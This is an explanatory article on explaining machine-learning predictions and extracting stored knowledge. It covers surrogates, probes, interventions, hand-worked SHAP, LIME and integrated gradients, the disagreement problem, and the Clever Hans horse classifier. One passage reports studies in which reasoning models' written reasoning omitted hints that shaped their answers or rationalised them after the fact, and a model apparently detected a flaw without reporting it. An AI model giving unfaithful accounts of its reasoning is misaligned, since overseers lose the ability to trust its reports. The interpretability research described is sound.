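# Explaining single predictions and extracting what a machine learning model has learned

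## What it means to explain a prediction and to extract stored knowledge

Machine learning models score loan applications, read X-rays and answer questions in ordinary language. In most cases, a training procedure found the rules they follow, and nobody wrote those rules down. Explainable AI, also called interpretability, tries to explain what these models do in terms a person can understand. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the field to the linear regressions of the early nineteenth century, whose few coefficients a reader can interpret directly. They date its present boom to about 2015, a few years after a deep neural network won a well-known image recognition contest.

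Some methods explain a single prediction, and others try to extract what the model has learned as a whole. A method that does well at one of these tasks can be useless for the other, though people often treat them as the same task.

### Weights, activations and outputs

A trained model is a function, *f*, that turns an input into an output. Take a tiny invented network that decides on loans. Its inputs are an applicant's income and debt, in thousands of dollars, and age in years. From these it computes two intermediate numbers and then a decision:

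- margin = 1 × income − 1 × debt
- age copy = 1 × age
- approve if 1 × margin + 0 × age copy is greater than 20

The multipliers are the network's weights. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs fit the training examples, and after that they stay the same for every applicant. The margin and the age copy are activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. Ana is 30, with an income of 45 and a debt of 30, so her activations are (15, 30). Her margin of 15 is below 20, so the network refuses the loan.

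The same division applies to large networks, which have billions of weights and many layers of activations. Recording the activations is easy, but working out what they mean is hard. In Yascha Mounk's interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, who studies the insides of neural networks at Northeastern University, says that looking at a handful of neurons can take a neuroscientist five years, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals in minutes.

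Stored knowledge is anything a model can compute or output because of its trained weights, whether or not it shows in a given output. In the loan network, every applicant's age remains available, but it never affects a decision because of the zero in the last step.

### Local and global explanations

A local explanation is an account of why a model gave one particular output for one particular input. A global explanation is an account of how the model behaves over all the inputs its users intend it for. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, cover both with a single formal definition. Let *A* be a region of possible inputs, and let *T* be one of a family of simple candidate models. Write L(T, f, A) for the error *T* makes in imitating *f* on that region, and Ω(T) for the complexity of *T*, for instance its number of rules. Then *T*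 explains *f* on *A* if

L(T, f, A) ≤ (the lowest error any candidate can reach on A) + ε, and Ω(T) ≤ κ,

where ε is a small tolerance and κ is a cap on complexity. Only the choice of *A* separates the two kinds of explanation. For a local explanation of the output at an input x\*, *A* is a ball: every input within some distance *r* of x\*. For a global one, *A* is the whole region of use.

A simple model that imitates a complex one in this way is a surrogate model, and its fidelity is how often it gives the same output as the original. Near Ana, the rule "approve if income is above 50" is a fair surrogate for the loan network. For five applicants with incomes of 45, 48, 51, 52 and 53 and debts of 30, 29, 32, 30 and 31, the rule and the network agree on four, a fidelity of 80 per cent. They disagree on the applicant with an income of 51, whose income exceeds debt by only 19. The rule is unreliable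 far from Ana. For example, the network lends to someone with an income of 30 and no debt, but the rule would not. The rule "approve if income exceeds debt by more than 20" has a fidelity of 100 per cent everywhere.

The definition only requires *T* to imitate *f* nearly as well as the best candidate does, so if every candidate imitates *f* badly, a bad imitation still qualifies. Anyone who offers a surrogate as an explanation therefore needs to report its fidelity and, if the surrogate is local, the size of the ball.

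Even high fidelity is limited because it compares only outputs. Deleting the age copy from the loan network would change none of its decisions, so no surrogate's fidelity would change either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about real systems, noting that two models with identical outputs may compute them in quite different ways, one of them through brittle shortcuts. An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation the model actually performs. Faithfulness is hard to establish because, as Molnar and colleagues note, nobody has the true explanation of a complex model to compare other explanations with.

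### Coverage, vocabulary and subject

The words "local" and "global" describe only whether an account of a model covers one input or all of them. Accounts also differ in their vocabulary, which may consist of input variables or of units inside the model, and in their subject, which may be the model's outputs or what its weights hold. Each of these three can change while the others stay the same, as the loan network shows. A local explanation therefore need not be expressed in terms of inputs, and looking inside a model does not always give a global view.

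"Ana would have got the loan with a debt below 25" covers one applicant and uses input variables. "The network approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt by more than 20" also uses input variables but covers all applicants.

Ana's result can also be explained in the model's internal units: "the margin activation was 15, and the last step needs more than 20." This is still a local explanation. Barez and colleagues describe two groups of studies on circuits, which are sets of connected components that together produce some behaviour. One group looks for the components behind a capability, such as comparing numbers, across a whole dataset of questions. The other traces how a model reached its decision on one query, usually with units that sparse autoencoders or similar tools have extracted from the activations. Both groups examine the model's internals, but the query-level studies are still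 local.

The subject can change too. "For Ana, the network holds an age of 30" concerns the same applicant and the same internal units, but it describes what the weights make available and doesn't explain her refusal. An account of stored knowledge also doesn't have to use internal units. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used only text inputs and outputs to work out which facts 13 language models had stored. They gave each model a Wikipedia passage that broke off just before a name or date, and asked it to complete the statement or answer a question about the missing item. They counted the fact as encoded if most of the gradable answers were right.

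### Three tests of whether a model knows something

Bau, in the interview with Mounk, boils the study of neural networks down to two questions: "what does it know, and what does it use?" With models that produce language there is also the matter of what they state. That makes three tests of whether a model "knows" something:

- the model states it when someone asks;
- an observer can read the information from its activations;
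- changing that information changes the output.

The standard tool for reading a model's activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from them. To probe the loan network for age, researchers would collect the activations of many applicants, label each applicant as over 40 or not, and train the classifier. The classifier will learn to use the copy of age and make no mistakes. Training also identifies a direction in the space of activations, here (0, 1), along which age increases. A direction that represents a concept is called a concept vector.

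In an intervention, researchers deliberately alter a network's activations or weights to see whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. If they move Ana's activations 30 steps along the age direction, from (15, 30) to (15, 60), the probe now classifies her as over 40, but the network still refuses the loan. Age has no influence on this network's decision, even though it can be read perfectly from the activations. If they instead move her original activations 10 steps along the margin direction, to (25, 30), the network approves the loan.

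The arithmetic is the same in a language model. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) replaces the activations *h* at a point in the text with h + m·α·w, where *w* is a concept vector of length one, α is the average size of the activations in that layer and *m* sets the strength of the intervention. Other interventions copy activations from one input to another. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) took a model's encoding of one beaker in a text about beakers and replaced it with the encoding from a text in which that beaker ended up empty. The model then behaved as if the beaker were empty.

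Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing another, and the failures run in several directions.

A probe can sometimes read a fact from a model that the model does not state. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three language models of 7 to 9 billion weights and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They measured knowledge of a fact as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer ranked higher. Ranking by a probe gave scores on average 40 per cent higher than ranking by the model's own output probabilities. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent, but the probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones. For 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although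 the model never produced it in 1,000 tries.

It is debatable how hidden such facts are. Calderon and colleagues, whose team shares three members with Gekhman's, suggest that the right prompt might bring out many of them. In their tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without "thinking" (working through intermediate steps before answering). A wrong answer may therefore be due more to the wording of the question than to a gap in the weights. A right answer may not mean that the model had stored the fact, either. When allowed to think, some models answered correctly about facts they had failed to complete in the original passage. They may have inferred the answer from other facts or guessed well, though the completion test could also have missed something they had stored.

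In an experiment reported in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found that how well a probe could read information from a model's activations did not indicate whether changing those activations would change the model's answer. They trained an image model to count black shapes on a blank background, which it did without error. The model divides an image into patches and computes activations for each patch at every layer. Huang and Chang took an image with two shapes and a copy with one shape erased, then transplanted the activations of the surviving shape from the two-shape image into the one-shape image. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from one to two, even though a probe could read the count from such patches only poorly. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from them with over 90 per cent accuracy, but transplanting them did not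 change the answer. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the count has by then moved to a separate summary position, from which the model takes its answer. The experiment used only one small model and 20 pairs of images, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that readable information must be in use.

Language models show a similar gap. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked the same internal features by how closely they aligned with a probe's weights and by how strongly they affected the model's true-or-false answer. Many features that the probe relied on appeared to be only readouts, with little effect on the answer, while a smaller set influenced both the probe and the answer.

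A model's account of its own reasoning can also differ from the reasoning it used. Xiros and colleagues cite experiments in which reasoning models rarely mentioned hints that had influenced their answers, and others in which the written reasoning was often a rationalisation after the fact. In their own study, they trained one probe to detect whether a mathematics problem is unsolvable and another to detect whether the model's text treats it as unsolvable. When a prompt strongly hinted that an unsolvable problem might have no solution, only the text probe's reading changed in 55 per cent of cases for Gemma 4 31B, and only the problem probe's reading changed in 8 per cent. This is consistent with the model detecting the flaw but not reporting it. However, the problem probe was trained on whether each problem was actually unsolvable, which is only a proxy for whether the model had detected this,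 and the probe may have picked up traces of the editing that made the problems unsolvable.

These tools can mislead. A flexible enough probe may learn to work out a property itself from incidental cues, so Barez and colleagues recommend training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy. A probe that fails may be too weak to find information that is present. An intervention that doesn't change the output may have missed a second copy of the information elsewhere in the network. Some philosophers would also require more evidence than any single test can provide. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses an account from Nicholas Shea, on which a pattern of activations represents something only if the pattern carries information about that thing, the system uses the information to succeed at its task, and the pattern can be wrong for some inputs.

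The right kind of account depends on who needs it. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, use the example of a bank. A refused applicant wants to know the main reasons for the refusal and what could reverse it, which calls for a local explanation in terms of things like debt, while a regulator checking compliance with the law wants to know how the whole system behaves. A developer looking for errors may start from one odd output and then need to know how widespread the fault is. An auditor worried about age discrimination should also examine stored knowledge, because rules describing the loan network's decisions would not mention age, even though a small change to the network's last step could make those decisions depend on it. Scientists who hope to learn something new from a model mainly want its stored knowledge, including whatever its outputs do not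 show.

The first of the nine cases below is a two-input model small enough to solve by hand. The next cases cover image classifiers, a pneumonia model, a network that adds, and a chess program. Three studies of language models follow, and the last case is a clinical model from 2026.

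## A two-input model worked by hand

Many local explanations are attributions, which score how much each part of an input contributed to one output. LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients are three of the best-known attribution methods. For a model with only two inputs, all three can be computed by hand, and the scores are easy to compare with everything the model does.

Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, and take two models:

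f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + 1 − x₂) / 2

The output of *f* is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. The output of *g* rises with x₁ and falls with x₂.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |

The prediction to explain is at (1, 0), where both models output 1. Both have a mean output of 0.5. They disagree at the other three inputs, most of all at (0, 1), where *f* gives 1 and *g* gives 0.

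### Shapley values

Shapley values come from 1950s game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the members and the model's output as the winnings. Their version is called SHAP.

Start with no knowledge of the input, so that the best guess at the output is its mean. Then reveal the input values one at a time and note how much the expected output changes at each step. The order of revealing can matter, so the Shapley value of an input is its average change over all possible orders:

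φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out input *i*. There are *n* inputs in all and |S| of them in *S*, and v(S) is the mean output when the inputs in *S* keep their values and the rest vary. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two inputs it is always ½:

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

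For *f* at (1, 0), the four means are:

- v(∅) = 0.5, the mean over all four inputs
- v({1}) = 0.5, the mean of f(1, 0) = 1 and f(1, 1) = 0
- v({2}) = 0.5, the mean of f(0, 0) = 0 and f(1, 0) = 1
- v({1, 2}) = f(1, 0) = 1

So φ₁ = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and the same steps give φ₂ = 0.25.

For *g*, v(∅) is again 0.5 and v({1, 2}) is again 1, but v({1}) and v({2}) are each the mean of 1 and 0.5, which is 0.75. So φ₁ and φ₂ are both ½(0.75 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.75) = 0.25.

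In *f*, learning one value doesn't change the expected output until the other is known, so the whole rise of 0.5 is credited to whichever input comes second. In *g*, each input adds 0.25 in either order. Averaging over the orders gives both models the same explanation, in which a mean of 0.5, plus 0.25 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂, makes 1. At (0, 1), the scores for *f* are again 0.25 and 0.25, but those for *g* are −0.25 and −0.25, a difference that can't be predicted from the explanation at (1, 0).

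Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values combine three properties. The scores and the mean add up to the output; a missing input scores zero; and if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its score does not fall. The proof applies only after someone has defined what it means for an input to be missing. Here it means averaging over 0 and 1 with equal weight. Suppose instead that x₁ is 1 for 90 per cent of the population and x₂ is 1 for 10 per cent, independently. With the same model, the mean of *f* is then 0.82, v({1}) and v({2}) are both 0.9, and the scores at (1, 0) drop to 0.09 each.

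Correlated inputs cause more trouble. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* that filling in missing values independently produces combinations that never occur in reality. Exact calculation is also difficult because the number of sets doubles with every extra input, so software usually approximates. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared the SHAP software's rankings of inputs with those from exact Shapley values for 3,200 predictions by decision trees. The rankings matched completely in 113 cases, or 3.5 per cent.

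### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a surrogate model near the input. The method, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first makes variants of the input by switching parts of it off, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs the model on each variant and gives more weight to variants closer to the original. It then chooses the surrogate *s* that minimises

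Σ π(z) [f(z) − s(z)]² + Ω(s)

where *z* runs over the variants, π(z) is the weight of a variant and Ω(s) is a penalty for complexity. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where *D* is the distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The surrogate is usually a weighted sum of a few parts of the input, and its weights are the attribution.

Two inputs give only four variants, so sampling is unnecessary. Let z₁ be 1 if x₁ keeps its value and 0 if it flips, and define z₂ likewise for x₂. The surrogate is s = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂. It needs no complexity penalty because it has only two inputs.

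| Variant of (1, 0) | Input | f | g | Weight, if each flip halves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep both | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| flip x₁ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | ½ |
| flip x₂ | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | ½ |
| flip both | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | ¼ |

We first give all four variants equal weight. The mean of *f* is ½ both over the variants that keep x₁ and over those that flip it, so w₁ = 0. By symmetry w₂ = 0, so the LIME explanation gives both inputs zero importance.

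Now let the weight halve with each flip. Among the variants that keep x₁, *f* is 1 with weight 1 and 0 with weight ½, a mean of ⅔. Among those that flip it, *f* is 0 with weight ½ and 1 with weight ¼, a mean of ⅓. The difference gives w₁ = ⅓, and w₂ is the same. (Subtracting means is legitimate here because the weights treat the two flips as independent.)

More generally, if each flip multiplies the weight by *r*, both scores for *f* are (1 − r)/(1 + r). They range from 0, when all points have equal weight, to almost 1, when the neighbourhood is very small. For *g*, both scores are ½ whatever the weights, because (z₁ + z₂)/2 equals *g*. The scores for *g* are twice its Shapley values because LIME here compares keeping an input with flipping it, while Shapley values compare keeping it with an average of the two.

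At r = ⅓, the scores for *f* are also ½ and ½, so LIME too can give both models the same scores. But the surrogate for *g* fits perfectly, while the one for *f* accounts for only 40 per cent of the weighted variation in *f*'s output. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, and they suggest showing users an estimate of the fit. In this example, the fit is the only sign that the two models differ.

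LIME's scores don't always add up to the output either. With halving weights, w₀ is 1/9, so the surrogate gives 7/9 at (1, 0), where *f* gives 1. Lundberg and Lee attribute such mismatches to LIME's rule-of-thumb weights, and derive different weights with which the same kind of regression computes Shapley values.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an input changes, which makes it a natural candidate for an attribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show why the gradient at the input itself will not do. Take a model whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, even though the input has plainly raised the output. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients all the way along a straight line from a baseline input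 x′ to the actual input *x*:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The gradient of *f* is 1 − 2x₂ with respect to x₁ and 1 − 2x₁ with respect to x₂. The line from the baseline (0, 0) to (1, 0) consists of the points (α, 0). The gradient with respect to x₁ is 1 everywhere on this line, and x₁ changes by 1, so the score for x₁ is 1. The input x₂ does not change, so its score is 0.

From the baseline (1, 1), x₁ stays at 1, so its score is 0. The input x₂ falls from 1 to 0, and its gradient is −1 along the way, so its score is −1 × −1 = 1. All the credit has moved from x₁ to x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the model's output at the baseline is near zero, but *f* is exactly 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so both baselines pass this check.

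With (0, 1) as the baseline, both inputs change, and the points on the line are (α, 1 − α). The gradient for x₁ is 2α − 1, which averages to zero over the line, and so does the gradient for x₂. Both scores are 0, as they should be if they explain the difference between the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), because those outputs are equal. Averaging the scores over all four possible baselines, including (1, 0) itself, gives 0.25 for each input, which are the Shapley values.

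| Scores for x₁ and x₂ at (1, 0) | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| LIME, weight halves with each flip | ⅓, ⅓ | ½, ½ |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1, 0 | ½, 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 1) | 0, 1 | 0, ½ |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 1) | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |

In each row for integrated gradients, the scores add up to the difference between the output at (1, 0) and the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness. Shapley values have it too, with the mean output in place of the output at the baseline. With two inputs, completeness requires a₁ + a₂ to equal the change in output (*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, 2026). One of the two scores can still take any value, and the path determines which. For *f*, on a path from (0, 1) to (1, 0), changing x₁ first gives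 scores of −1 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Changing x₂ first gives 1 and −1, and the straight line gives 0 and 0. All three pairs add up to 0, which is the change in output.

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by proving that no other single path always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Averaging over several paths can also do this, which is how Shapley values work when the baseline is a single input. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley method gives each input ½. They concede that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other." Other researchers have since derived the straight line from other axioms, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each derivation fixes the class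 of methods and the path in advance.

Integrated gradients also depend on outputs that may never occur in use. The formula (x₁ − x₂)² agrees with *f* on all four inputs but differs between them. From the baseline (½, ½), both scores at (1, 0) are 0.25 for *f* and 0.5 for (x₁ − x₂)².

### What the scores cannot settle

Many other models share the Shapley values of *f* and *g* at (1, 0). The difference f − g has Shapley values of 0 and 0 there, so adding any multiple of it to *g* doesn't change the explanation. For any number *t*, the model g + t(f − g) outputs 1 at (1, 0), has a mean of 0.5 and has Shapley values of 0.25 and 0.25. At (0, 1) it outputs *t*, which can be arbitrarily large.

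Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove a general result in this spirit. It has three assumptions:

- the attribution method is complete;
- it is linear, meaning that if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs;
- the class of possible models is moderately rich, which roughly means that a model's behaviour near the input places little restriction on its behaviour further away.

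Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy the first two conditions, and neural networks easily satisfy the third. So someone who uses the scores to infer how the model behaves around the input may do no better than random guessing.

The two small models illustrate what that means. Suppose someone wants to know whether flipping both inputs at (1, 0) would change the output. It would for *g* but not for *f*. The Shapley values are identical, so any rule for reading them must answer "yes" with the same probability *p* in both cases. The rule is right about *g* with probability *p* and right about *f* with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss, and no cleverer rule can raise the total. (The theorem itself is about continuous inputs, so it does not formally cover this example.)

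The third assumption matters a lot. In a linear model, the Shapley value of an input is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. If everyone knew the model was linear, a score of 0.25 for x₁ = 1 would imply a weight of ½, and a score of 0.25 for x₂ = 0 would imply a weight of −½. The model could then only be *g*.

The theorem doesn't show that the scores are wrong or that they mislead about every model. It also doesn't cover methods that are not complete, such as LIME in its usual form, which have other problems. Most importantly, evaluating each model at (0, 1) still answers the question about flipping both inputs. Ana, the refused loan applicant with a debt of 30, could likewise find out whether a debt of 24 would be low enough by having the bank run the network with that figure. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends first stating the task concretely,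 whether it is finding spurious inputs or advising applicants like Ana, because simple repeated evaluations of the model can then outperform many elaborate attribution methods.

### Credit for irrelevant inputs

Huang and Marques-Silva object to Shapley values on different grounds. They call an input relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values, once fixed, guarantee the output. Their example has three inputs. If x₁ is 1, the output equals x₂, and otherwise it equals x₃. At (1, 0, 1) the output is 0. Fixing x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 guarantees this output, and no minimal set includes x₃, so x₃ is irrelevant even though its Shapley value is ⅛.

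x₃ gets its credit from the steps at which x₁ is still unknown. Learning that x₃ is 1 then raises the expected output from ½ to ¾, because the switch might be pointing at x₃. A relevant input can also get no credit. At (1, 1, 1), x₁ is relevant, but its Shapley value is 0 because its positive and negative contributions cancel. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs, an irrelevant input can outrank relevant ones.

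One defence of Shapley values is that they measure something other than relevance. An input is guaranteed a Shapley value of zero only if it never affects the model, and x₃ affects the switch whenever x₁ is 0. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, acknowledge this defence but argue that an irrelevant input should get a value of zero. They add that someone who changes the output by altering as few inputs as possible will never alter an irrelevant one. This is a good reply for someone who wants to know what to change, but a weaker one for someone who wants to know how each value moved the expected output, since ⅛ is the correct answer for x₃.

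In *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, themselves among the critics, reject the conclusion that explainable AI should give up Shapley values. They attribute the flaws solely to defining v(S) as the mean output, and they replace that definition. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) states that such "corrected" scores must be zero exactly when the input is irrelevant.

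One way to meet this requirement is to set v(S) to 1 if fixing the inputs in *S* guarantees the output, and to 0 otherwise. The switch at (1, 0, 1) then gets ½, ½ and 0, as the critics want, because irrelevant inputs no longer get credit. But this choice still doesn't distinguish *f* from *g*. Both get ½ and ½ at (1, 0), because in each model only the two values together guarantee an output of 1.

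### Disagreement in practice

People who use these methods at work seldom have a complete table of outputs. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. It bothered them when the methods named different top inputs, put them in a different order or gave them opposite signs. One interviewee described a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Different numbers did not bother them, since nearly all thought the numbers could not be compared between methods.

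Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. One network predicts from seven inputs whether the COMPAS algorithm rates a defendant's risk of reoffending as high or low. On this network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced opposed rankings for at least some defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, the results depended on whether the methods scored patches or pixels. LIME and SHAP, which both scored whole patches, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and a related method, SmoothGrad, scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

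The team also showed conflicting explanations to another group of about 25 researchers and engineers and asked how they would resolve the conflict. In 86 per cent of responses, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know. The table of scores for *f* suggests that there is often no single right choice. Its rows differ because they compare (1, 0) with different things, so choosing between them means deciding which comparison is of interest.

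*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explainers agree about them. This may confuse users less, but the explainers' agreement is not evidence that they are faithful, since they could all miss the same thing.

Explanations also vary when the method stays the same and the model changes. Salih and colleagues trained four kinds of model to recognise people who had had a heart attack, using ten variables from 1,500 participants in the UK Biobank health study. The models had similar accuracy, but body mass index came last in SHAP's overall rankings for two of them, seventh for another and third for the fourth. In LIME's explanations for one participant, alcohol consumption was evidence for a heart attack in two models and against it in the other two. Explanations can vary even between training runs of the same network. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks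 that classify heart recordings, attributions from copies trained with different random starting points had an average correlation of only 0.52.

Some of this variation may be faithful. If two inputs carry much the same information, one model may rely on the first and an equally accurate model on the second, and their explanations ought to differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In its simulations with two equally important inputs, their order flipped between models about half the time. When the two inputs have equal effects, the theorem also covers conditional SHAP, a version of SHAP that takes the correlation into account. It is therefore a mistake to read one model's ranking as a fact about heart disease.

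### An exact division of one output

Shapley values and integrated gradients divide one output exactly among the inputs, relative to a declared baseline. At (1, 0), x₁ and x₂ each added 0.25 to *f* relative to the average input, while x₁ added everything relative to (0, 0). Neither statement has a definite meaning without its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that sets insurance premiums from credit data, where the amount matters and the items ought to add up to it. A customer who asks why a premium is £200 above the average can get an itemised answer that adds up to £200, but cannot infer from it how the premium would change with a different credit history.

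The scores also don't show which inputs are related to the outcome in the real world. A model might calculate the weight of some fruit by subtracting the weight of the empty basket from the weight of the full one. The basket's weight has no statistical connection with the amount of fruit, but subtracting it cancels an error in the other measurement. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients all give suppressors non-zero scores. Those scores describe the model correctly, because it does use the basket's weight.

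A score can still suggest what to investigate. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on posts kept out of training. For one post, the highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The researchers then checked the training data and found that "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Deleting the headers was not enough to fix this, because the classifier then used the names of people who posted often.

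## Copyright marks and hospital tags in images

Out-of-place words in one post's explanation exposed the newsgroup shortcut. Image classifiers learn shortcuts too, and researchers often look for them with heat maps, which are attributions drawn as pictures of which pixels influenced the prediction. A heat map can help confirm a suspected shortcut, but researchers disagree about whether it can reveal one that nobody suspects.

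### The horse classifier

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a popular collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network pretrained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small visual patterns in several areas of the image and passes the summary to a linear model. They recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of about 82 and 80 per cent respectively.

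The network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright mark there or along the bottom edge, because those photographs came from the same online collection of horse pictures. Nobody had noticed this in almost a decade of using the benchmark.

The researchers then erased the mark from a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the mark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier detected a horse. Erasing the mark made almost no difference to the neural network. The paper's title refers to Hans, a horse that appeared to understand questions but was picking up cues from the questioner's face, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts.

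### Relevance propagation

These heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the model's output and passes it backwards one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit *j*, and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j*, typically the activation of unit *i* times the connecting weight. At the input layer, every pixel has a score, and the scores add up to the output.

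In the loan network, Ana's final score was 15, all of it from her margin. Her income of 45 contributed 45 to the margin and her debt of 30 contributed −30. Income therefore gets 45/15 × 15 = 45, and debt gets −30.

A common variant divides relevance separately among positive and negative contributions, with weights α and β that add up to 1. If α = 1 and β = 0, income gets 15 and debt gets 0, even though Ana was refused because of her debt. If α = 2 and β = −1, the setting that Lapuschkin and colleagues used for the deep network, income gets 30 and debt gets −15. All three pairs add up to 15, so the total is no reason to prefer one of them.

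A high score on the copyright mark does not show what the model would predict without it, so the researchers had to erase the mark to find out. One would expect this limitation from the impossibility theorems for attribution.

### Clustering many heat maps

A heat map explains one prediction. Four in five horse photographs had no copyright mark, and a person who looked only at those might have found nothing wrong. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) argues more generally that someone who doesn't know where a shortcut occurs would have to inspect a great many heat maps before concluding that a model has none.

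Lapuschkin and colleagues automated much of this work with Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It has four main steps:

1. Compute a heat map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink each heat map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each heat map to the *k* others most similar to it, where *k* is the logarithm of the number of images, and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
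4. Show the groups to a person, who works out what each has in common.

The third step uses a standard result about graphs. Let *W* be the matrix with a 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere, and let *D* be the diagonal matrix of how many links each heat map has. The number of zero eigenvalues of D − W equals the number of completely separate groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so SpRAy looks for several eigenvalues close to zero and then a sudden jump. (The researchers used a rescaled version of D − W.)

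SpRAy found that the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses in four ways: from the horse and rider, from the copyright mark in upright photographs, from the copyright mark in wide photographs, and from hurdles and other showjumping scenery. Neither the photographs nor the neural network's heat maps split into these groups, which suggests that the groups reflect the Fisher vector classifier's own strategies.

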